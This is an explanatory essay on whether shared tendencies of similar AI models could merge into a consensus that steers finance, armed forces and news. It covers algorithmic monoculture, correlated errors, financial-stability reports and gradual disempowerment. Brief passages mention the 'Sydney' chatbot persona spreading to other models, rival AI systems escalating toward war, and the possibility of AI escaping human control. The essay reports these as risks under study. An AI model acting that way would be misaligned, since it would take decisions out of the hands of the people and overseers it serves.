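# Could a single emergent AI consensus steer markets, militaries and news systems?

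## The claim and what would have to be true for it

Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and organisations now use them to write, advise and act. An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as placing trades or messaging other agents. Banks, armed forces and news organisations increasingly rely on a few similar models for such work. Some people fear that the models' shared tendencies could merge into one self-reinforcing consensus, which would in effect determine the decisions of all three kinds of institution. The consensus would be emergent, meaning it would arise from the systems' similarity or interaction without anyone setting it.

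Suppose a navy announces, in clumsy English, that it will "suspend passage" through a strait for a one-day exercise. A news organisation's LLM summarises this as a closure of the strait. A trading agent built on a similar model makes the same mistake and buys oil. An intelligence analyst's LLM drafts a brief that lists a blockade as likely. The editor sees the oil price rising, the trader sees the headline, and the analyst cites both as corroboration. They believe they have three pieces of evidence, but all three come from the same misreading. The full claim requires the mistake to persist even after ships are sailing through again the next evening, when one would expect it to end.

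### Where the term "monoculture" comes from

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share data or components. When decision-makers rely on different algorithms, the term is polyculture. Both words come from farming, where a monoculture is a single crop. In 1970 a new race of fungus destroyed about 16% of the US corn crop. Seed producers had used one genetic trait to make most of that year's hybrid seed, and the fungus was unusually damaging to plants with that trait. The epidemic lasted one year, and *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* treats its end as a success for publicly funded research.

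Computer security borrowed the word "monoculture". *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly in operating systems left most of the world's computers open to the same viruses at the same time. It said that spare copies guard against random faults but do little against an attack that can reach every copy, which calls for machines of different kinds. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) modeled the idea formally for decisions such as hiring. It proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than what each firm used before.

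Organisations can be part of a monoculture without buying the same product. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a "component sharing hypothesis", under which the same people are more likely to be rejected everywhere if the organisations judging them use one foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) or models with the same training data. Models from rival companies can also overlap, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists similar internal designs, shared sources of web text and similar methods of tuning a model towards answers people prefer.

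Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning shared algorithms based on a quick analogy with crops. The analogy also covers only part of the fear about a consensus. Corn plants with a common weakness can die together, but nothing in the analogy corresponds to AI systems influencing one another's opinions or pushing events toward a particular result.

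### Erring together, coordinating and steering

AI systems can make the same mistakes on the same cases without any contact, just as two students who learned from the same faulty textbook can give the same wrong answers without copying from each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes monoculture failures, which come from how the systems were built, from conformity, which comes from agents influencing one another while they work.

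Systems coordinate when what each one does depends on what the others do or seem likely to do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes this from mere similarity. It uses "primary" monoculture for similarity that models show without any incentive to match, and "strategic" monoculture for similarity that rises or falls with the incentives. In its experiments, LLMs made far more similar choices than people did even when matching brought no reward, so agreement among models is weak evidence of coordination. Testing for coordination requires changing the reward for agreement and seeing whether the agreement changes too.

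*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that no one could deduce from the parts alone. By that definition, if three models misread an announcement in the same way without interacting, their shared error is not emergent. The fear of an AI consensus is broader, because it also includes agreement that arises only because the models are similar, as long as nobody arranged it.

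Steering an institution means moving its decisions towards a particular outcome and bringing them back when something disturbs them. A thermostat steers a room's temperature in this sense, while a heatwave only raises it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to describe this difference, developed for simulated markets. It splits each trading agent's action into a corrective part, proportional to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a non-corrective remainder. If the true value is $120 and the price is $100, the corrective part is the buying that responds to the $20 gap. The remainder is everything else, such as a response to a recent trend or a news story.

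The corrective part already resembles steering, because after each shock it pulls the price back towards the true value, which is where most people want a market price to be. An AI consensus that governed markets would have to pull prices in the same way towards some other target.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

The case for worrying about likeness rests on a short piece of statistics. Take N models whose errors each have variance s, a measure of how widely the errors scatter around their mean. Let r be the average correlation between pairs of models: 0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of size s and N(N−1) covariances of average size rs, which gives:

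variance of the average = [Ns + N(N−1)rs] / N² = (1−r)s/N + rs

The term (1−r)s/N shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but rs doesn't depend on N. It is the risk floor, the part of the group's average error that remains however many members join, because the members share it. Geer and colleagues' point about computers is similar. Spare copies reduce only the part that shrinks, and lowering the floor requires members that differ.

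A related formula converts a group of similar models into the number of fully independent ones whose average would be equally reliable:

effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)r)

For large groups this approaches 1/r. With s = 1 and N = 1,000, the two formulas give the following.

| Average correlation r | Variance of the average | Effective number of independent opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
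| 0.1 | about 0.10 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | about 0.50 | about 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a thousand opinions worth only about ten independent ones. This is not specific to AI. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent information sources is worth a smaller effective number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be surprisingly low. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same effective number for yes-or-no votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine LLMs from seven model families and found them worth about 2.2 independent votes.

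A high correlation does not by itself mean a large risk, because the floor is the product of r and s. Ross and colleagues note that more capable models might make errors that are more correlated but smaller, in which case the floor could rise or fall.

The formula also measures scatter, and a constant bias produces none. Suppose a market contains only AI agents, and each round they move the price P by λ(F − P) + b, where F is the true value, λ is the strength of their correction and b is a small bias they all share. The price settles at F + b/λ and returns there after a shock. If F is $120, λ is 0.5 and b is $5, it settles at $130. These agents could have almost no variance in their errors and still hold the price ten dollars above its true value. Ross and colleagues define their non-corrective remainder to average zero, so their risk floor doesn't include this kind of bias. Anyone looking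 for steering therefore has to find out where decisions settle and whether they return there, which correlations can't show.

### Five conditions

For an emergent consensus to steer all three kinds of institution, five things would have to be true.

1. The models are alike. The likeness that matters is in their errors, since two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether different LLMs correlate more closely with each other than with the truth. A fair test also has to allow for hard questions, on which even unrelated models would tend to fail together.

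2. Their likeness reaches real decisions. The passage of a model's tendencies into the decisions of the people and organisations that use it is called transmission, and it can be weak even where models are nearly identical. People overrule advice, ignore it or combine it with other sources. If each institution gives a model's judgement weight w and its own staff's judgement the rest, and the staffs' errors are unrelated to one another and to the models', then the risk floor falls from rs to w²rs. Half weight leaves a quarter of the floor. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) treats transmission as something to measure in its own right, using an online platform where people forecast events whose outcomes later become known.

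3. The agreement reinforces itself. This needs a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs return as its later inputs, either as evidence or as training data. UNU's *The Invisible Handshake*, an article from the United Nations University, describes one such route. AI systems cannot tell original information from a framing that came from another system, so each transfer strips away context while confidence grows. People can close the loop as well. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a supervisor who sees several agents agree will think the work has passed several checks, when a shared weakness may have produced the agreement. But a loop can also die out. If each pass carries forward half of an error, about 3% of it is left after five passes. If each pass carries forward 110%, the error has grown by about 60%. The condition holds only if the ratio stays at or above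 one while outside facts keep coming in.

4. The agreement links markets, militaries and news. Coupling means that what happens in one institution changes decisions in another. Simultaneous mistakes are not enough, because three institutions with the same model can go wrong on the same day without affecting each other at all. Evidence of coupling would be a change in one institution that would not have happened but for the change in another. Newspapers moved share prices long before LLMs existed, so the claim also needs AI to make such links stronger or harder to interrupt.

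5. The agreement directs outcomes instead of merely causing failures. Decisions would have to settle at a result that the models' shared tendencies determine, and go back to it after a disturbance. Nobody may have chosen that result. If a vendor or a government had built the lean in on purpose, the institutions might behave in exactly the same way, but the steering would belong to whoever did it.

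The imagined strait shows what each condition adds. Likeness and transmission alone would produce a false headline, a bad trade and a mistaken brief on the same afternoon. If the agreement also reinforced itself, the false report would persist after the navy corrected it, perhaps because later summaries drew on earlier ones. With coupling, the jump in the oil price would raise the analyst's estimate of war, and the estimate would then leak and move the price again. That would be a serious crisis, possibly a deadly one, but it would count as steering only if headlines, prices and military assessments drifted back towards "blockade" after the ships had sailed through.

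### Four views

The full claim combines ideas from several literatures that are seldom connected. Work on monoculture contributes the idea that models are similar and share failures. Studies of interacting agents add the idea of agreement that nobody designed, though the scenarios Darius and colleagues develop are for electricity grids and social welfare. Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their market results carry over to other domains. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to stating the full claim. It covers the economy, culture and states, and argues that a loss of human influence in one can worsen the loss in the others. However, its argument starts from AI replacing human labour and thought, and does not depend on the models agreeing.

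Views on this question fall roughly into four groups. The first, which takes its structure from Kulveit and colleagues, holds that institutions that hand more and more of their thinking to similar systems could come to be directed by a consensus that no person controls. The second, which follows Kleinberg and Raghavan, expects shared models to produce shared failures, sometimes severe ones, but not to govern anything. The third expects people to do the steering, because AI can extend the influence of whoever controls it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses this possibility under the heading of concentrated power. The fourth doubts that monoculture is as harmful as its critics suppose, either because institutions will remain diverse or because agreement often helps. Hedden and Raghavan give the most careful philosophical defence of this position, arguing that some considerations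 favour monoculture over polyculture.

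## The view that a shared consensus could come to govern institutions

People who hold the first view expect banks, ministries and newsrooms to hand over judgements to AI models gradually, one at a time and each for a good reason, until the models' shared assessment settles most questions. The argument has six steps. Different writers have defended different steps, usually to support some other conclusion.

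1. Institutions adopt AI because their rivals do. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that let AI make faster and eventually better decisions. States face the same pressure from other states, especially in defence. The first competitor need not be a machine working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on how people use LLMs in practice, argues that people will probably compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. A bank could therefore keep all its analysts and still take most of its judgements from a model.

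2. The models displace human judgements that used to differ. A thousand loan officers have a thousand sets of habits and prejudices, so an applicant whom one officer rejects for a silly reason can try another. A single scoring system replaces them all with one set. The lost variety may be hard to recover, because Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does.

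3. Similar models supply similar assessments. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, point out that the training that makes models helpful and safe also suppresses unusual answers. They accept that demand from scientists will push companies to build more varied models. But they expect that pressure to be weak in finance, legal work and government communications, where institutions often prefer consistency and cautious wording.

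4. Each institution treats the others' agreement as independent confirmation. Suppose three sources each get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, and both answers seemed equally likely at the start. If the sources are independent and all three answer yes, the chance that yes is correct is about 93%. If all three took their answer from one model, it is still 70%. Anyone who can't see the common origin will be far too confident.

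5. Dissent becomes costly. An official who overrules the model and turns out to be wrong has to explain why, while one who followed it can point out that everybody else did too. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could work in a future with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Institutions treat human deliberation as a slow, expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time they do, they become worse at deliberating, which makes bypassing people look more sensible the next time.

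6. Nobody is in a position to reverse the result. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives several reasons why people might struggle to step in. The powerful may benefit from the arrangement, any group that gives up AI alone may lose to the others, and people may no longer have the skill or speed to find the source of a problem. In armed forces, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns, control may shrink in steps too subtle to notice until people have already ceded authority. It also calls for a formal definition of this kind of loss, without which it is hard to know what to monitor.

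The fourth step has the most direct link to an emergent consensus. UNU's article on the "invisible handshake" describes people who ask one model for a summary and then paste it into another to refine it or get a second opinion. Across millions of users, this habit produces what the article calls a "distributed consensus", which neither the developers nor the users intended. The article argues for this effect but does not measure how often it happens or how far the models' answers converge. It also says the effect may matter little in routine tasks, where people quickly fix mistakes.

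Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add a reason why such a consensus could be harder to correct than a newspaper's error. An AI assistant makes its mistakes in private conversations rather than in public, where competitors could attack them. It may also take part in a person's work, personal decisions and casual talk throughout the day.

The sixth step is the easiest to overstate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. A ministry that would need five years to rebuild its staff has a serious problem but does not meet that standard.

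### Drift, collapse and exclusion

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose influence over society bit by bit as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people. Workers have received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and they decide what firms produce by how they spend that income. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Ideas spread through people, so a belief that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them.

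People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on people matters more. They compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, because a government that doesn't need taxes from its citizens has less reason to listen to them.

The three systems could drift from human control together because power in one brings power in the others. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend the money on lobbying for rules that let it replace more. Remedies can also backfire. If a government pays an income to everyone who has lost a job to AI, it protects them financially but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

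Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment is more likely if things go wrong "in a correlated way", by which they mean a correlation between the economy, culture and the state, not between AI models.

Proponents' closest example of a tendency that models share is "Sydney", a volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Nobody intended this pattern to spread, but it did little harm, and companies now usually modify their products to prevent it.

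Bales describes a similar loss of control as one possible result of a "polycrisis", in which several harms from AI make one another worse. "No human hand holds the wheel", but the AI systems are rivals. One trades to enrich a company while another manages an economy to benefit a nation, and their competition could end in war. Bales also expects AI to perform best when it pursues targets that are easy to measure, such as GDP, even where people care about something else. If many institutions set the same target, their decisions might repeatedly favor it. That would be a kind of steering, but it would come from a goal people had set rather than a leaning the models shared.

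In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes a theory of accumulative risk, in which many small disruptions could wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The analysis covers economic, political and military systems, so it overlaps with the fear about markets, militaries and news. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, disinformation, surveillance and mass unemployment have already weakened the world when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response, partly because manipulated media have destroyed trust, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

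These institutions affect one another strongly, but they have no consensus. Before the blackout, an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one already run separate technologies and financial systems, and propaganda tailored to each person keeps people in separate bubbles. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that humanity has survived earlier collapses by pointing out that today's societies are far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. This interconnection is a good reason to expect failures to spread, but not to expect the institutions to agree.

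The term "algorithmic leviathan" refers to automated systems that make uniform judgements about people across much of a sector, such as hiring or lending. The name suggests something closer to a ruling consensus, since Thomas Hobbes used "Leviathan" for an all-powerful state. The argument behind the term starts from the concession that an employer whose software rejects someone because of a meaningless quirk in its training data has chosen its software poorly, but has not wronged that person merely by being arbitrary.

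The moral problem begins when most employers use the same software, or rival products trained on the same data. A person the software rejects then has nowhere else to apply. A meaningless quirk in the software can't justify exclusion on that scale.

The proposed remedy is to add randomness. Suppose two hiring models each find nine of the ten best applicants but miss different people. If every firm uses the first model, the person it misses gets no interviews. If each firm instead picks one of the two models at random for every decision, the firms lose no accuracy, and the chance that ten firms all miss that person is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

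Hedden and Raghavan contest the complaint about exclusion. Even if the complaint is right, an algorithmic leviathan excludes people without steering the institutions that use it. If one firm hires an applicant whom all the others rejected, the argument includes no mechanism that would push that firm to reverse its decision.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues come closest to describing a consensus with political effects. They argue that public agreement could depend less on shared evidence and more on leanings that the models share. They worry that societies would then make worse collective decisions, but they do not claim that the models' leanings would govern. They also describe the opposite danger, that assistants which flatter each user could harden existing disagreements, and they think it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

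A revised version of *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists the flattening of opinion among the risks that current methods of making models safe and helpful can cause. If that is right, using these methods to make each model safer could also make the models more alike.

### From agreement to government

Even if all six steps are correct, and banks, armies and newsrooms get the same answers to most questions, those answers don't necessarily govern them. Institutions can act on a shared prediction and still change course when it turns out to be wrong, just as people put away their umbrellas when the forecast rain doesn't come. Humans could also lose control of these institutions without anything else taking control.

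People already live under forms of governance that no one person runs. No one person sets the world price of wheat, for example, yet it influences what farmers plant. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* compares LLMs to markets and bureaucracies, which it counts among "institutions of governance". The comparison answers the objection that governance requires a ruler with intentions, but it does not show that LLMs govern anything.

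Holders of this view still need to identify a force that would bring institutions back when they stray from the consensus. Self-fulfilling beliefs could be that force. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Economists have a related idea called performativity, in which a theory or model helps create the reality it describes.

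A shared AI assessment could work in the same way. For example, a healthy company might have loans from ten banks and need at least six of them to renew to survive. All ten use similar models, which wrongly rate the company as likely to fail. The banks refuse to renew, the company fails, and the rating looks accurate.

If a loan officer at one bank overrules the model and renews the loan, the company still fails, the bank loses its money, and the officer follows the model next time. The same happens if up to five banks break away. They return to the models' assessment because departing from it loses them money. Had the models rated the company as sound, all ten banks would have renewed and it would have survived. The models' shared leaning therefore determines which outcome the banks settle on, and this would be steering in the full sense even though nobody chose the outcome.

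Such a consensus would also be fragile. If six banks renew their loans together, the company survives, the banks get their money back, and the models turn out to be wrong. One outside lender or a government guarantee could have the same effect. The consensus can hold only while enough of the banks rely on similar models and nobody else can finance the company or guarantee its debt.

The mechanism also works only where beliefs help to make themselves true. The first tanker to sail through a strait will disprove a false report that a navy has closed it. But if every insurer believes the report and refuses to cover the ships, the tankers may stay in port and the strait will be closed in practice. Two armies that each expect an attack can likewise confirm each other's fears by mobilising. The view is therefore plausible for credit, confidence and military confrontation, and much weaker wherever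 people can discover a mistake before anyone acts on it.

Jedlička uses the same idea to criticise the gradual scenarios. How people interpret AI also changes what happens, and people who see it as a threat may organise against it. Jedlička objects that the scenarios of both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback loops that make the danger worse but none that slow it down. The scenarios also leave too little room for conflict and for differences between countries. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, and their choices can produce models that behave differently.

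Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't, and they fear that AI-equipped security forces could stop protests before they have any effect. But they also believe people can still intervene now, so the irreversible loss they describe is a forecast.

History suggests that people would likely resist an AI consensus, but it doesn't show that resistance would work. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. Opponents of an AI consensus could succeed without stopping the technology, though. In the example of the ten banks, six would be enough if they kept judging the company for themselves and judged it correctly.

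## The view that shared models cause failures together but do not govern

Two lenders that use the same flawed credit model can lend to the same bad borrowers, and two funds with similar trading models can try to sell the same bond on the same morning. Economists and financial authorities mostly worry about accidents of this kind. They expect similar models to make the same mistakes at the same time and to crowd institutions into the same investments, which makes the whole system more fragile. This can happen whenever similar models influence real decisions. It doesn't require a consensus that pushes in a consistent direction, and one shared mistake may push the opposite way from the last.

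### How a better algorithm can make decisions worse

Shared algorithms can do harm even without a crisis. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare their theorem to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver because each has good reason to use it.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, in which case its mistakes are independent of the other firm's. Or it can buy a ranking from the only vendor of a more accurate algorithm. If both firms buy it, they receive the same ranking, with the same mistakes.

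Suppose there are three candidates. Ann would be worth 100 to either firm, Ben 50 and Cal nothing. In the Mallows model, a standard statistical model of imperfect rankings, the probability of a ranking depends on how many pairs of candidates are in the wrong order. Each wrong pair divides the probability by a number φ, so a higher φ means greater accuracy. Let φ be 2 for the staff and 2.2 for the algorithm. The six possible rankings then have these probabilities:

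| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability, staff | Probability, algorithm | Hired if both firms use this ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 0 | 38.10% | 41.39% | Ann and Ben |
| Ann, Cal, Ben | 1 | 19.05% | 18.81% | Ann and Cal |
| Ben, Ann, Cal | 1 | 19.05% | 18.81% | Ann and Ben |
| Ben, Cal, Ann | 2 | 9.52% | 8.55% | Ben and Cal |
| Cal, Ann, Ben | 2 | 9.52% | 8.55% | Ann and Cal |
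| Cal, Ben, Ann | 3 | 4.76% | 3.89% | Ben and Cal |

The algorithm ranks Ann first about 60% of the time, and a firm's staff do so about 57% of the time, so a firm hiring alone should use the algorithm. But if both firms use it, they both miss Ann whenever it ranks her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. When each firm relies on its own staff, both miss her 11.6% of the time.

The difference arises after a mistake, such as the first firm hiring Ben. If the algorithm led to that hire, the second firm has to use the same ranking, which already contains one error, and such rankings put Ann ahead of Cal only 69% of the time. The second firm's own staff would make a new ranking and put Ann ahead of Cal 76% of the time, even though they are less accurate than the algorithm overall.

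The average value of a firm's hire depends on what both firms do:

| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 62.07 | 61.35 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.08 | 61.94 |

A firm gets a better hire on average by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and their average hire quality is 61.94, lower than the 62.07 they would have had if both had relied on their staff. If only one firm went back to its staff, its average would drop to 61.35.

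The general proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' staff. Sharing it does harm, because the firm that hires second would do better with a fresh ranking. The next step is to raise the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own staff. At that point, two firms that share the algorithm each do as well as a firm that uses staff against a rival with the algorithm. Such a firm does worse than it would if its rival also used staff, because a more accurate rival takes more of the good candidates. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, both firms strictly prefer it, but both are still worse off than if neither used it.

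In the example, this trap exists only when the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, the algorithm's extra accuracy more than makes up for the loss from sharing it, and both firms gain.

The proof assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better, on average, than its second. It also assumes that a firm does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both assumptions always hold in the Mallows model, but Kleinberg and Raghavan advise caution because that model does not depend on how much the candidates differ in quality. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard way to describe imperfect rankings, sharing an algorithm has no effect. With one kind of random error and 15 candidates, a firm can even do better by using its rival's algorithm than by using an equally accurate ranking of its own.

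Keeping human recruiters preserves less variety than the theorem assumes if recruiters at both firms have the same prejudices. One could also object that the basic model leaves out firms that combine several algorithms.

The losses can be small. The firms in the example lose about 0.2%, and Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in a different three-candidate case. When they simulated three firms choosing among four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. They also constructed cases where sharing turns a gain into a loss. They warn that people may not notice the damage, because no shock draws attention to it.

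The theorem partly supports the fear of a consensus, since it explains why firms might keep using a shared algorithm that makes them all worse off. But the firms have an incentive only to use the algorithm, not to make any particular decision. In the model, the algorithm's mistakes are random and don't systematically favour Cal, and a firm that happened to hire someone else would have no incentive to go back to Cal.

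### The same people losing everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan study the harm to employers, while Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study the people whom the algorithms judge. They use "outcome homogenization" to mean the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker.

One measure of shared failure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems' failures were unrelated. For example, if three lenders' models each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, unrelated errors would lead all three to wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000. If all three wrongly reject five in 1,000, the score is 5. A score above 1 doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, because some applicants may be hard for any model to judge.

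They then tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people more often. Sharing training data reliably raised the score on three fairness datasets. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that compares only groups could miss much of it.

The researchers adapted two shared foundation models, CLIP for images and RoBERTa for text, to several tasks each. To their surprise, sharing a model didn't always make outcomes more alike. The effect depended heavily on how they adapted the model. Training a small added layer while leaving the shared model unchanged consistently produced more homogeneous outcomes than adjusting the whole model for each task.

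CLIP and RoBERTa are now old models, and companies today often give an LLM written instructions instead of retraining it. If the pattern carries over, this practice would tend to make outcomes more alike, but these experiments did not test it.

Human employers also discriminate, but unevenly. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that attributed 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions to 21% of firms. A common vendor could remove that variation. They note that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on one hiring software supplier, HireVue. However, a supplier may customise its product for each client.

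Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) later examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech, using 11 datasets, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They repeatedly found people whom every available system got wrong. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly, so the number whom every system got wrong rarely fell. This is a reason to doubt that steady progress alone will solve the problem, though the study did not show that shared components caused the failures.

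These studies tested systems that sort cases into categories, before LLMs became common in offices. Later work found shared errors in LLMs too, including the nine that Kohli tested. But as with the algorithmic leviathan, these errors exclude people without steering institutions, and a lender may profit by approving someone all the others rejected.

### What financial authorities fear

Banks and funds affect one another more than employers do, so a shared mistake can spread further. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, examined this danger for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. They wrote as part of its scientific advisory committee. They list five familiar ways in which financial systems get into trouble:

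- Banks can't quickly sell their assets to repay depositors who want their money at once.
- Many institutions are exposed to the same risk.
- Institutions owe one another money, so one failure leads to others.
- A critical service has too few suppliers.
- Borrowing magnifies booms and busts.

Cecchetti and colleagues then ask which features of AI could worsen each of these five risks. They list the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first because it could worsen all five. Reliance on a few providers and the similarity of models come next, and each could worsen four. The ranking doesn't measure severity, and they point out that a feature linked to two risks could be more dangerous than one linked to four.

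Other authorities have similar worries. Kerbl (2025), in *Good AI, bad for banks?*, compared assessments by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the Bank of England and the European Central Bank. The risks these institutions named most often were opaque models, herding, cyberattacks and reliance on a few suppliers. The FSB, which coordinates financial authorities across the G20 and beyond, warned in November 2024 about dependence on outside providers and markets moving together.

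Herding is the risk closest to a shared consensus. Suppose fifty funds have bought the same bond on the advice of similar models, and a news story then leads all the models to rate the bond as risky. The funds sell together, and the price falls further than the news justifies. Funds that bought the bond with borrowed money then have to sell more to repay their lenders, which pushes the price down again.

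This is a feedback loop that pushes prices further in whichever direction they are already moving, rather than back towards a target level. Cecchetti and colleagues describe the same process in a boom, when rising prices increase the value of collateral and make it easier to borrow and buy.

Herding predates AI. Cecchetti and colleagues note that risk managers learn the same theories from the same textbooks, and four suppliers already have more than half the market for financial risk management systems. They expect AI to make this worse because a flaw in a widely used model could cause many institutions to fail at once. They add that traditional stress tests, which focus on what banks owe one another, would not capture this risk well.

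So far this channel is mostly a fear. Cecchetti and colleagues say that flash crashes, such as the one in May 2010, have done limited damage to the financial system because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. They thought it "too early to tell" what AI might bring. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which LLMs were less prone to bank runs than simpler learning algorithms, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. This is some evidence against assuming that LLMs will always act as a herd.

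Financial firms' use of AI has grown. In a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks, most neither used AI for the listed purposes nor planned to do so soon. Cecchetti and colleagues used this survey but warned that it was out of date. By autumn 2026, nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks used generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The two figures come from different questions, so they don't measure the growth exactly.

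Financial firms can use AI without letting it decide, however. In a speech reported by The Brussels Times, ECB president Christine Lagarde cited a 2026 survey in which only 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* likewise found that four of the industry's five most common uses were back-office work. A model that does back-office work at many banks is unlikely to make them all sell on the same day. But the 5% figure doesn't measure how often people approve a model's recommendation without much thought. Cecchetti and colleagues worry that success in good times will lead people to trust AI too much and take more risk.

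The ECB returned to the subject in November 2026. Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026) found that a common technology could expose financial institutions to the same risks even if they used it for different tasks, as EconoTimes reported in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). One bank might use a provider's model to assess borrowers and another to detect fraud. Their decisions would have little in common, but a failure at the provider could disrupt both.

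The paper also described a channel that doesn't depend on financial firms using similar models. AI may upend companies that borrow from banks or whose shares investors hold. If those companies fail, their lenders and shareholders lose money no matter how they make decisions. In Kerbl's scenario of rapid AI progress, the main concern becomes loan losses following layoffs and company failures.

Dependence on a few suppliers is the best-documented channel. ECB researchers Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned in *The rise of artificial intelligence* that risks might increase if financial firms used AI widely and its suppliers were concentrated. By November 2026, the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) described "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" as already amplifying risk.

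Such reliance led to a widespread failure outside AI in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers around the world. The machines failed together because they ran the same software, and someone had to repair each one by hand. Cecchetti and colleagues use the outage to illustrate the risk of a service with too few substitutes.

The authorities mostly propose stronger versions of tools they already have. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend adjusting the capital and liquid assets that banks must hold, improving the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, and adapting how central banks lend in a crisis. The ECB paper calls for better data on how firms use AI and stronger oversight of critical providers. Emergency lending could also break a self-fulfilling consensus like that of the ten banks, though less reliably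 if the central bank used the same models and made the same mistake.

The authorities don't dismiss the more extreme fears. Cecchetti and colleagues consider two "potential features" of AI: it might become self-aware and escape human control, and people might depend on it so completely that they could no longer do the work themselves. The second resembles the loss of skill that Kulveit and colleagues expect, but neither possibility requires different models to agree.

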